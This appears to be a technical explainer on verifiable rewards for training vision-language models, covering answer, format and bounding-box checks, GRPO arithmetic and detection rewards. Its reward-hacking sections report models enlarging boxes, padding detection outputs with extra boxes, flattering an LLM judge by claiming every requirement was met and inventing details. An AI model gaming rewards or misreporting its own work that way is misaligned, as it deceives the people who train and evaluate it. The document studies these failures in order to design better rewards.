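# Verifiable rewards for visual reasoning: answer, format and bounding-box checks, and how models game them

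## How rule-checked rewards train a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images or video along with text and produces text. People use these models to read values off charts, solve geometry problems from a diagram, or get the coordinates of a box around an object they describe in words. Developers train the model on very large collections of images and text, often followed by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers. Many now add a stage of reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes its own responses, a procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely.

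For several years the reward usually came from a reward model, a second neural network that developers had trained on people's preferences between responses. A verifiable reward comes instead from a fixed rule, applied by a short program that compares the response with a stored correct answer. *ASTERISM* (2026) traces the name to Tülu 3, a language-model project. The approach became popular with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published that January. DeepSeek trained a text-only model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on rule-based rewards, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek said it kept neural reward models out of the reasoning tasks because they had proved open to exploitation in large-scale training, and because retraining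 them took computing power and complicated the process.

Rule-checked rewards suit vision well because many visual tasks already come with exact annotations, as *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out. A program can use these annotations, such as a box drawn around the described object or a recorded count, as an answer key. *Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun and colleagues) describes the computation such rewards require as "negligible". Rules also avoid a problem with reward models, which are most reliable on responses like those in their own training data and can become less reliable as reinforcement learning changes the responses. A check that the answer equals 12 stays the same throughout training.

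The check itself is inexpensive, but it needs an answer key, and *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that human labels are too costly to scale. It instead uses the majority vote among the model's own answers as the key. The paper estimates that 72% of these majority answers were correct in the first round of training and 61% in the third.

### Answer, format and overlap

The exact-match reward pays for a correct final answer. Write $o$ for the response and $y^*$ for the stored answer:

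$$R_{\text{match}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{norm}(\text{extract}(o)) = \text{norm}(y^*) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Most of the work is in the two functions, extraction and normalisation. Extraction finds the final answer in a response that may run to thousands of words, so the model is prompted to put it in a marked place, often a LaTeX box. In *ARS-VLM* (2026), the program takes the last properly closed box and gives a reward of 0 if there is none, even if the right number appears a line earlier. Normalisation then converts the two answers to a common form. For example, "1/2" and "0.5" differ as character strings but match once the checker converts both to numbers. For *Vero*, an openly published training recipe, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) cleaned the stored answers in advance by stripping units and currency signs, converting numbers to decimals and reducing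 multiple-choice answers to a single letter. How far to normalise depends on the task. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), the technical report on two released models, notes that "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a mathematics problem but different answers when the task is to transcribe printed text.

Models can earn reward on multiple-choice questions by guessing, and normalisation does not prevent this. A model that picks at random among four options has an expected reward of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25 without using the image, and on yes/no questions it gets 0.5. Sarch and colleagues discarded datasets of binary questions for this reason. The GLM developers rewrote multiple-choice questions as fill-in-the-blank ones.

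The format reward pays for layout:

$$R_{\text{format}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } o \text{ has the required layout} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the version that Shen and colleagues used for locating an object, the program checks for tags around the reasoning, followed by tags around the answer, with a box of four coordinates inside the answer. A one-line regular expression can do this. It doesn't evaluate the reasoning, so a careful derivation and a row of filler words get the same reward. Developers use the format reward to make the answer easy to extract and to keep the reasoning separate from it. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, used no format reward. Their program returned 0 whenever it could not extract an answer, and they found that this was enough for the model to learn the format.

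Developers who keep both rewards usually combine them in a weighted sum, $R = w_{\text{match}} R_{\text{match}} + w_{\text{format}} R_{\text{format}}$. DeepSeek weighted the two equally. Later work tends to give format a small weight. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) uses 0.1 for format and 0.9 for matching, on the ground that format is easier to learn than accuracy. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) uses weights of 1.0 for the answer, 0.5 for the quality of the boxes or points that the model cites, and 0.1 for each of two format checks.

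The third reward applies to grounding, that is, locating in the image what a text refers to. Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the area that two boxes share by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(B \cap B^*)}{\text{area}(B \cup B^*)}$$

Suppose the true box $B^*$ runs from 100 to 300 pixels horizontally and from 100 to 200 vertically, and the model predicts a box $B$ of the same size but 50 pixels too far to the right, from 150 to 350. Each box has an area of 200 × 100 = 20,000, and their overlap has an area of 150 × 100 = 15,000. Together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 15,000 = 25,000, so the IoU is 15,000 / 25,000 = 0.6. Shifting the box by a quarter of its width therefore reduces the reward by 40%.

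Unlike the exact-match reward, this one gives a better box a higher score. But any box that misses the object entirely scores 0, whether it lies just outside the object or in the opposite corner. Developers have adapted the idea in several ways. The GLM reward is the number of boxes whose IoU exceeds a threshold, divided by the total number of boxes. *InternVideo3* (2026) applies the same ratio to stretches of time in a video. Shen and colleagues used plain IoU as the reward for a single described object, and average precision, which scores a whole list of boxes, for images with many objects.

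### From rewards to a changed model

Most work on vision-language models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), to turn these rewards into training updates. Each reward needs a baseline for comparison, because a score of 0.6 is good on a hard image and poor on an easy one. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, about the same size as the model, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with the model's other responses to the same question.

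It begins by sampling. The model receives one image and one question and writes several responses, with enough randomness that they differ: 8 in the experiments of Shen and colleagues, 16 for DeepSeek-R1, 64 for DeepSeekMath. The rule then scores each of them, giving rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$. From these comes the advantage of each response, its distance from the group's mean in units of the group's standard deviation:

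$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

The update is meant to make a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Every token (a word or part of a word) in a response gets the same advantage. If a model misreads a diagram partway through a response but still reaches the right number, the update reinforces the misreading along with the rest of the response.

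The update itself has a brake. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of the response under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO maximises, on average over the group,

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

The clip function holds $\rho_i$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a response with a positive advantage stops contributing once the update has made it 20% more probable, and one with a negative advantage stops once it has become 20% less probable. (DeepSeekMath computes the ratio token by token; the principle is the same.)

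Clipping limits one round of updates, and over thousands of rounds a model can still travel far. The last term, the KL penalty, is a charge for distance from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek estimates the distance for each sample as

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities under the reference model and the current one. If they agree, the estimate is 0. If the current model makes a response twice as probable as the reference model does, it is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19, and with a weight $\beta$ of 0.04 the charge comes to less than 0.01. Advantages are typically around 1, so this is a light restraint. Some developers make it lighter still. DeepSeek-R1 had a weight of 0.001 and a reference model that DeepSeek replaced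 with the latest version every 400 steps. Shen and colleagues set the weight to 0.04 for finding a single object and to 0 for detection, and the GLM developers discarded the penalty. It can help: when Chen and colleagues added one to the training of a 3-billion-parameter model, its score on DynaMath, a visual mathematics benchmark, went from 15.6 to 18.8, while on LogicVista, a test of visual logic, it slipped from 38.3 to 37.8. But the penalty measures only how far the model has moved. It is blind to whether the movement was towards the skill or towards a trick.

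### Why a small format weight can act like a large one

Because GRPO divides by the spread within the group, the absolute size of a reward can vanish from the calculation. Take a hard question to which the model writes four responses, all with wrong answers, two of them in the correct format. With a format weight of 1 the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Now lower the format weight to 0.1. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. The group's push towards tidy layout is exactly as strong as before. (Some programs compute the standard deviation with $N-1$ in place of $N$, which gives ±0.87 in both cases.)

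The weight has an effect once at least one answer in the group is right. Suppose the answer has a weight of 1, and the group contains one response that is correct and well formatted, one that is wrong but well formatted, and two that are wrong and badly formatted.

| Response | Advantage, format weight 1 | Advantage, format weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, good format | +1.51 | +1.73 |
| Wrong, good format | +0.30 | −0.43 |
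| Wrong, bad format (two responses) | −0.90 | −0.65 |

The update encourages a wrong answer with a neat layout when the weight is large, and discourages it, as the designers presumably wanted, when the weight is small. The small weight therefore works on questions the model already answers correctly some of the time. On questions it always fails, the model can learn only layout, and the small weight does not weaken that learning.

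Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe the same loss of information in general terms. With two responses and two all-or-nothing rewards, the pairs of totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all yield identical advantages. They also report that when one objective is much easier than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights. Their experiments covered only text (calling software tools, mathematics and code), so applying these findings to images is an inference from the shared arithmetic. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) makes a related claim about vision, that the format reward saturates early in training and then dilutes the accuracy signal. Under plain GRPO this can be only partly right, because a bonus that every response in a group receives raises the mean by the same amount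 and cancels out. Any dilution has to come from groups in which some responses still miss the format.

One fix is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, which gives the all-wrong group advantages of ±0.5 with the large weight and ±0.05 with the small one. In the tool-calling experiment of Liu and colleagues, a model trained this way did as well on the task as others but never learned to follow the format consistently. Their own method is another fix. It normalises each reward separately and applies the weights afterwards, so a weight of 0.1 shrinks the format advantage to a tenth. A third fix is to give the format reward only when the answer is correct, which makes every reward in the all-wrong group 0.

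A group whose responses all earn the same reward gives the model no training signal, because each reward equals the mean and every numerator in the advantage formula is 0. (Programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) This happens whether the responses are all correct or all wrong, so developers look for questions of middling difficulty. For STEP3-VL-10B, a model released in January 2026, developers tried each question 24 times and kept those that the model solved sometimes but not always (*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, 2026).

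### Reward hacking and three faults in a reward

Reward hacking means gaining reward through a gap between the rule and the intended task. The model doesn't have to plan this. The update strengthens any response that scored above its group's average, and it strengthens rare successes most. If one response in eight uses a trick by chance and scores 1 while the other seven score 0, its advantage is +2.65. A rare correct solution is strengthened in the same way, which is why the method can teach difficult skills.

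A faulty reward for one task can harm a model's performance on others. The GLM developers trained one model on many kinds of task at once, with a carefully tuned checker for science and mathematics and a poor one for questions about several images. The model learned shortcuts that repeatedly exploited the poor checker. After about 150 steps, the science and mathematics reward stopped growing, and scores on benchmarks in those subjects fell sharply.

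The rule sometimes accepts bad outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines the false positive rate as the probability that an incorrect response receives the reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that enlarges its bounding boxes to raise their IoU. Learned judges have the same weakness, and it is often worse. In a GLM pilot run, a model learned to answer a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10", which the language model grading it accepted.

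Rules can also reject good outputs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example from text-only mathematics in which the stored answer was 448/15625 and the checker gave 0 to the equal decimal, 0.028672. Over 500 problems, that checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while a language model grading the same problems wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. Rules also differ in how many correct answers they reject. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), four checkers received the same set of answers, each rewritten in a form provably equivalent to the correct one, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

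Under GRPO, a false rejection teaches the model to avoid a correct answer. If four responses are all correct and the checker rejects one for its notation, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the rejected response gets an advantage of −1.73. Such errors have led some developers back to model-based checkers for part of the grading. The STEP3-VL-10B developers kept fixed rules based on IoU or distance for boxes and points, but had a large language model grade general answers because it coped better with variations in notation and with flawed answer keys. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers produced more false rejections as the models in training got stronger, while model-based checkers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to hack during training.

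A reward can also fail when the checker makes no mistake, because a model can solve the task without the skill it was meant to train. The model may reach the right answer by guessing among the options or by using hints in the wording of the question. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) describes this problem in a reward for true-or-false judgements on images, which a model can earn by guessing or by following superficial patterns. When the skill the model avoids using is looking at the image, the method is a visual shortcut. *Checking the Checkers* notes that whether such cases count as false acceptances depends on what the reward is supposed to reflect. If it is supposed to reflect valid reasoning, a right answer from flawed steps is already a false positive. A stricter comparison with the answer key can stop the checker from accepting wrong answers, but it can't prevent shortcuts, because their answers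 already match. Preventing those requires different questions, or a reward that depends on what the model did with the image.

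## Finding one described object with an overlap reward

In referring expression comprehension, a model receives an image and a phrase describing one object in it, such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left", and returns the coordinates of a box around that object. This task is the strongest case for rule-checked rewards in vision, because a guessed box seldom overlaps the right object enough to earn a reward.

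Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, also had room to improve. Shen and colleagues note that it scored about six points below Grounding DINO, a specialised detector less than a tenth of its size, on one standard test set.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same boxes

For VLM-R1, Shen and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, three datasets whose phrases mostly identify an object by its appearance or position. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning on the annotated boxes and the other with GRPO, using the same learning rate for both. The GRPO copy wrote some reasoning and then a box, and its reward was the box's IoU with the annotated box plus a format reward.

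The test sets included new phrases from the same three collections, along with LISA-Grounding, a harder collection whose phrases require inference. In one example, the model has to work out which player is the goalkeeper before it can draw the box. The scores are percentages of correct boxes.

| Test set | Before training | Fine-tuning, 600 steps | Reinforcement learning, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
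| RefCOCO | 88.70 | 88.70 | 90.55 |
| RefCOCO+ | 81.95 | 82.25 | 84.30 |
| RefCOCOg | 86.05 | 85.95 | 87.10 |
| LISA-Grounding | 56.51 | 54.82 | 63.14 |

Reinforcement learning improved all four scores. Fine-tuning hardly changed the first three and lowered the last. The gap on LISA-Grounding was between 4.8 and 8.3 points at all six checkpoints, and from step 100 onwards neither copy's score varied by more than two points, so a lucky stopping point doesn't explain the result. However, Shen and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

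One likely reason for the difference, raised in *Vision-R1* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), is that fine-tuning grades coordinates as text and ignores their spatial meaning. If the stored box starts at 200 and the model writes 199, every digit is wrong, but the box is almost perfect and earns nearly full reward under IoU.

Shen and colleagues interpret the LISA-Grounding result as reasoning that carried over from easy phrases to hard ones, and as support for the existing slogan that supervised fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. But they measured where the boxes landed, and more accurate boxes don't prove better reasoning. They did not train a copy of the model with the same reward and no reasoning text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the reward.

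By step 100, the reinforcement-learning copy had already gained 5.3 of its eventual 6.6 points on LISA-Grounding. Its RefCOCO score had not changed, its RefCOCO+ score was up 0.65, and its RefCOCOg score was down 0.1. If the model had only become better at placing boxes, its results on the familiar phrases in the RefCOCO benchmarks should have improved too. The early training probably changed how the model approached a question. It may have learned to reason before answering, as the paper suggests, or merely to handle the prompt and required layout better.

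Two studies of satellite images point in different directions on this question. In *TinyRS-R1*, Köksal and Alatan (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model in stages and left stages out to measure their effect. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model placed 69.4% of boxes correctly. Adding GRPO with an IoU reward raised this to 69.5%, while adding fine-tuning on written reasoning instead raised it to 70.0%. Adding both raised it to 74.9%. Among these fine-tuned models, the reward made a real difference only to the one that had already learned to write out its reasoning. GRPO also helped the original model without any fine-tuning, but only from 6.7% to 16.1%. The comparison favours the view that reasoning matters, but the gain could also arise because a model that reasons at length produces more varied boxes, which gives GRPO more to choose between.

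*Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (Köksal and Alatan, 2025) applied GRPO directly to Qwen2-VL-2B, with no fine-tuning beforehand and as little as one training example. Before training, the model placed 9.5% of boxes correctly. Training on a single scene-classification question, which involved no box, raised this to 29.2%. Sixteen questions without boxes gave 31.8%, and 2,000 images, 843 of them with boxes, gave 61.8%. The gain of some 20 points without any overlap reward must have come from something more general, such as following the instructions or answering in a usable form.

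Qwen2-VL-2B started much lower than the model in VLM-R1, so the proportions don't carry over. The scores are also somewhat inflated because Köksal and Alatan evaluated every checkpoint and reported the best. Still, location accuracy can clearly rise before the model has had any training in location.

### Raw, thresholded and staged overlap

Shen and colleagues used IoU unchanged for this task. The simplest alternative is a threshold: a box earns 1 if its IoU is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The few-shot satellite study used a quantised reward, which flattens both ends of the scale and keeps the middle:

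$$R_{\text{quant}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if IoU} \geq 0.7 \\ \text{IoU} & \text{if } 0.4 \leq \text{IoU} < 0.7 \\ 0 & \text{if IoU} < 0.4 \end{cases}$$

Zhan and colleagues, from the team behind the Griffon vision-language models, use the same reward shape but raise its thresholds during training. In the first phase, a box with an overlap of at least 0.75 earns full reward, and one below 0.5 earns nothing. In the second, those thresholds rise to 0.9 and 0.75. They don't require an overlap of 1 for full reward because a perfect box is nearly impossible.

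The table below compares these rewards for three predicted boxes. The true box is 200 pixels wide and 100 high. The predicted boxes are the same size but lie 20, 50 and 75 pixels too far to the right, so their IoUs are 0.82, 0.60 and 0.45. Each cell gives the reward, followed by the advantage the box would have if these three responses made up a GRPO group.

| Reward | 20 pixels off | 50 pixels off | 75 pixels off |
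|---|---|---|---|
| Raw IoU | 0.82 (+1.30) | 0.60 (−0.16) | 0.45 (−1.14) |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 1 (+0.71) | 1 (+0.71) | 0 (−1.41) |
| Quantised | 1 (+1.37) | 0.60 (−0.37) | 0.45 (−1.00) |
| Vision-R1, first phase | 1 (+1.14) | 0.60 (+0.16) | 0 (−1.30) |
| Vision-R1, second phase | 0.82 (+1.41) | 0 (−0.71) | 0 (−0.71) |

(The Vision-R1 rows show only the part of the reward that measures box quality. The full reward also includes a format term and a recall term, which is the share of true objects found. For a single object, the recall term adds 1 to any box above the lower cut-off.)

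With a threshold, the middle box ties with the best box, and the update encourages both equally. With raw IoU, the update slightly discourages the middle box because a better box was available. In the second phase of Vision-R1, it counts as a failure, just like the box 75 pixels off.

Raw IoU gives feedback almost everywhere. Suppose three attempts on a hard image have IoUs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Raw IoU gives the best of them an advantage of +1.22, which shows the model how to improve. Every other reward in the table gives all three a 0, so the model learns nothing from the image. However, a box with an IoU of 0.3 may be centred on the wrong object, next to the right one, and raw IoU still reinforces it.

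Rewarding every difference in IoU can be a problem when the boxes are already good. Attempts with IoUs of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 also get advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within the group. Differences that small may be within the error of the person who drew the true box. A threshold or a quantised reward gives all three attempts the same reward, so the model isn't trained to prefer one over another. The drawback is that a loose box with an IoU of 0.71 then earns as much as a perfect one.

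Tightening the cut-offs is meant to avoid this trade-off. The early cut-offs are lenient enough for a weak model to get some reward. Once most of its boxes pass 0.75, those boxes all get the same reward and the training signal disappears. The stricter cut-offs then restore it. Zhan and colleagues also intend the second phase to prevent reward hacking.

Dividing by the standard deviation already stretches small differences in reward to full size. This makes part of Zhan and colleagues' argument less convincing, namely that boxes in a group often earn similar rewards, which limits learning, and that their cut-offs increase the contrast. The cut-offs change which boxes tie and how the rest are spaced. Zhan and colleagues report improvements of up to 50% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but they measured this for the whole method, including the recall and format terms, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the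 staging.

In the TinyRS-R1 study, Köksal and Alatan compared three of these reward shapes by training the same model with each. The model got 74.9% of boxes right with raw IoU, 73.6% with the quantised reward and 72.5% with a threshold at 0.5. The threshold reward came last even though it used the same criterion as the benchmark, which counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. That suggests the extra feedback from raw IoU is useful even when loose boxes are acceptable.

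The differences are small, though, and the experiment also applied the same three shapes to the grades for open-ended answers, so it changed two things at once. The threshold did slightly better on scene classification and general knowledge. In the few-shot study, Köksal and Alatan cite this comparison as their reason for choosing the quantised reward, which they describe as more stable and balanced. The results don't support this, since the quantised reward didn't come first on any of the four measures and the original paper calls raw IoU the best overall.

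### Letting the model correct its own box

A person who draws a box badly can look at it and adjust it. Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, tried to teach this to Qwen3-VL-4B. The model predicts a box, a program draws that box in red on the image, and the model looks at the result and predicts again. It makes three predictions in all. The reward for the whole sequence is

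$$R = \text{IoU}(B_{\text{last}}, B^*) + 0.1 \times \frac{\text{number of readable boxes}}{3}$$

so three readable boxes with a final IoU of 0.6 earn 0.7.

An earlier version of the reward had six parts, for improvement, convergence, efficiency, format, regression and stagnation, with 15 adjustable settings. Training with it was unstable. The rewards varied widely, and the parts partly cancelled each other, which left a noisy signal. For example, the convergence part, which rewards a box for settling, may work against the stagnation part, which penalises it for not moving. Tripathy and Krishnan give no scores for this version. They also say that VLM-R1 had shown plain IoU to be better than composite rewards for finding a single object. But Shen and colleagues ran no such comparison in VLM-R1, and their plain reward failed when the task was detecting many objects.

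GRPO alone did not teach the model to correct its boxes. The model repeated its first box, which gets the same reward at the last step as at the first. Tripathy and Krishnan therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on examples of correction. Each sequence in their first set started from a randomly displaced copy of the true box, and the model learned to start with a bad box. They replaced these with sequences that started from the model's own mistakes and moved step by step to the true box, with explanations written by a larger model.

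Without correction, the original model got 79.6% of 505 test images right, counting a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5. With correction, the trained model reached 82.0%, scored on the best of its three boxes for each image. Picking the best box meant comparing all three with the true box, which a user doesn't have. An earlier version of the paper reported only these best-box figures and concluded that the method worked. The new version rescores the same sequences using rules that a user could apply.

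| Which box counts | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| First box, no correction | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Last box | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Stop once the box barely moves | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| Box the model is most confident in | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| Best box, chosen with the true box | 82.0% | 82.0% |

The "mirage" in the title is the apparent gain of 2.4 points, about 12 images, which exists only for someone who already knows the answer. A user who takes the last box loses 5.5 points compared with not correcting at all, or 15.6 points if the model had no GRPO training. The original model, which had no training in correction, got the last box right only 17.0% of the time.

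The fault here was in the evaluation. The reward used the last box, which is the one a user would receive, and GRPO raised that score from 64.0% to 73.9%. It did so largely by teaching the model to keep its first box, which was the best of the three on 90% of images after GRPO, up from 76%. The reward was accurate, but training on it improved the score without teaching the model the skill that the designers wanted.

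A further test suggests that the model hardly used the picture of its own box. When Tripathy and Krishnan secretly drew the true box on the image in place of the model's prediction, the mean IoU of the next box rose only from 0.67 to 0.68. The model's confidence in a box was also only weakly correlated with the box's IoU, at about 0.22. In one example, it was about 95% sure of a motorcycle in the foreground, but the phrase described another one parked in front of a truck.

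The study covers one model, 2,400 training examples and two rounds of correction, so a larger model or a separately trained checker might do better. Its warning about evaluation applies to any method that produces several boxes and reports the best one.

### One model, ten checks

Recent training runs often combine many visual tasks and use the overlap reward as one of several checks. For Vero, a well-documented example from April 2026, Sarch and colleagues assembled 600,000 questions from 59 datasets and checked each answer with a method suited to its type.

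| Type of answer | What the check compares |
|---|---|
| Short text | Exact match after normalisation |
| Short text with several accepted answers | Match with any of them |
| Multiple choice | The chosen letter |
| Number | Mathematical equality, sometimes with a tolerance |
| Ordered list | Exact order, with a reduced reward for the right items in the wrong order |
| Action on a web page | Share of the stored fields that match, such as the action and its target |
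| Boxes | Overlap after pairing predicted boxes with true ones, with a threshold of 0.5 |
| Click | Whether the point lies inside the true box |
| Instructions | Share of the checkable requirements met, such as a length limit |
| Open-ended answer | A score from 1 to 10 by a language model |

This check makes up 80% of the reward and the format check makes up the other 20%, with a deduction for very long responses. The format check requires some text in the reasoning section but doesn't assess that text.

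Sarch and colleagues applied the recipe to five models that their developers had already post-trained. The models' average scores over 30 benchmarks rose by 2.9 to 5.4 points. The best of them, based on Qwen3.5-9B, reached 74.4. A sixth model, which had only been pretrained, gained 12.9 points and reached 73.0.

They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a single general-purpose math checker to test the value of separate checks. The model averaged 52.4 before training, 51.8 with the single checker and 57.2 with the full set. Most of the difference came from captions and instructions, where the model scored 34.3 with the single checker and 70.6 with the full set. The single checker was almost as good on charts and science. On the group of tasks that includes boxes, clicks and counting, the scores were 51.0 with the single checker and 55.0 with the full set. That gap is to be expected, since the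 single checker cannot give partial credit for overlap.

Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did better here than in VLM-R1, raising the score for that group from 50.1 to 52.7, although reinforcement learning raised it further. On AerialVG, which measures the mean IoU of boxes drawn in aerial photographs, three of the five post-trained models improved, one by 19.7 points, while the other two lost 2.0 and 4.6. A model trained only on locating, counting and searching wrote about 125 words of reasoning per question, while one trained on spatial puzzles and actions wrote nearly 2,000.

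When Sarch and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on charts alone, its score for locating, counting and searching fell by 3.2 points. When they spread the same number of examples over all the task types, its scores rose in every category.

The only gaming that Sarch and colleagues describe involved the language-model judge. In early runs, the model praised its own answers, for example by claiming to have met every requirement, and invented details such as the exact pixel gap between two fields on a form. The researchers told the judge to give the lowest score to any response that assessed itself, and they report that the stricter instructions stopped the gaming.

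## Object detection and the reward for extra boxes

In open-vocabulary detection, a model receives an image and a list of things to find, and returns a labelled box around every instance. Older detectors find only the categories their developers chose in advance, but here the user writes the list in ordinary language. It may include "tennis racket", "person wearing a hat on a tennis court" or something that isn't in the picture. The model must therefore decide how many boxes to draw, which it doesn't have to do when the task is to find one described object. A reward for detection has to grade the whole list of boxes, and the first rules that Shen and colleagues tried for VLM-R1 barely penalized extra boxes.

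### How average precision grades a list

The usual score for detection is mean average precision, or mAP. It combines precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of true boxes that the model found. A predicted box is correct if it has the right label and its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold such as 0.5. Each true box can match only one prediction, so a duplicate counts as incorrect.

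Detectors normally give each box a confidence score. For each category, the scoring program ranks the boxes by confidence and goes down the list, recording precision and recall after each box. Average precision is the mean, over all recall levels from 0 to 1, of the best precision the detector achieves at that level or above. Precision counts as 0 at any recall level the detector never reaches.

A false box lowers average precision only if a correct box ranks below it. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and a model draws ten boxes, two of them correct. If the correct boxes rank first, precision is 1/1 after the first and 2/2 after the second. Recall is then complete, and average precision is 1. The eight false boxes lower precision to 2/10, but recall can't rise further, so the lower values don't enter the average. If the eight false boxes rank first, precision is 1/9 at the first correct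 box and 2/10 at the second, and average precision is 0.2.

Most researchers use the scoring program that comes with COCO, a large collection of photographs annotated with 80 categories of everyday objects. The program calculates average precision for every category at each of ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and mAP is the mean of the results. A more lenient version, AP50, uses only the 0.5 threshold.

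Ignoring low-ranked false boxes makes sense for a detector that reports confidences, because a user can discard every box below a chosen confidence. A vision-language model writes its boxes as text, without confidences. VLM-R1 gave every box a confidence of 1 in both the reward and the evaluation. COCO's program keeps tied boxes in the order it received them, so within one image they are ranked in the order the model wrote them. The model can therefore write its best guesses first and then add more boxes without a penalty.

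### Boxes for objects that are not there

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on the Description Detection Dataset (D³), which uses full descriptions instead of category names. They added one to three descriptions from other training examples to each prompt as decoys, and instructed the model to answer "None" if it found nothing that matched any of the descriptions.

The reward did not penalize boxes drawn for decoys, the categories that the prompt names but the image doesn't contain. COCO's program leaves a category out of the mean average precision (mAP) if the images it is scoring contain no true box for that category. This hardly matters over a whole benchmark, because each category occurs in some image. But a training reward scores one image at a time, so every decoy is left out. If the prompt asks for dogs and a white swan, and the photograph shows only two dogs, a model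 that boxes both dogs perfectly gets an mAP of 1 whether it draws no swan boxes or fifty.

The reward doesn't penalize extra boxes, and occasionally one matches an object that the model would otherwise have missed. The longer list then scores higher than the others in its group, and GRPO reinforces it. Shen and colleagues found that the model learned to predict every category in the prompt, and their example shows it repeating the same boxes for a high reward. Its outputs grew much longer, most of all under AP50 without a KL penalty. *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* (2025), the team's post on Hugging Face, describes a similar run on COCO with the mAP reward. Among answers under 3,000 tokens, the average length grew from 140 to 241 tokens. The number of answers with 3,000 tokens or more rose from 281 to 534.

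Shen and colleagues tested the D³ models on two benchmarks. The first was COCO with the categories that had more than ten boxes removed, though the prompt always listed all 80 categories. The second, OVDEval, contains deliberately misleading descriptions and uses a variant of average precision designed to keep redundant boxes from inflating the score. The precision and recall figures below are for COCO.

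| Reward | COCO mAP | Precision | Recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.2 | 56.06 | 33.79 | 25.46 |
| AP50 | 11.4 | 45.33 | 31.85 | 21.46 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.02 | 33.34 | 21.68 |
| odLength | 21.1 | 67.34 | 43.84 | 31.01 |

Using mAP as the training reward lowered the model's mAP on the benchmark. The benchmark pools detections from all its images, so a false swan detection in one photograph can rank above a real swan in another, and every category counts toward the mean. Recall also fell slightly despite the long lists of boxes, possibly in part because some answers hit a length limit and left a list the program couldn't read.

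### A penalty on the number of boxes

The last row of the table shows the repair, which Shen and colleagues call odLength. It multiplies mAP by a factor that depends on the number of true boxes, $N$, and the number of predicted boxes, $K$:

$$R_{\text{odLength}} = \min\left(1, \frac{N}{K}\right) \times \text{mAP}$$

With 2 true boxes and 10 predicted ones, the factor is 2/10 = 0.2. If the model writes the two correct boxes first, mAP is 1 and the reward is 0.2. Without the eight extra boxes, the reward would be 1. In a GRPO group of these two responses, plain mAP gives both a reward of 1, so both advantages are 0 and the model gets no training signal. With odLength, the response without extra boxes gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. Boxes for absent objects also count towards $K$, so they now lower the reward.

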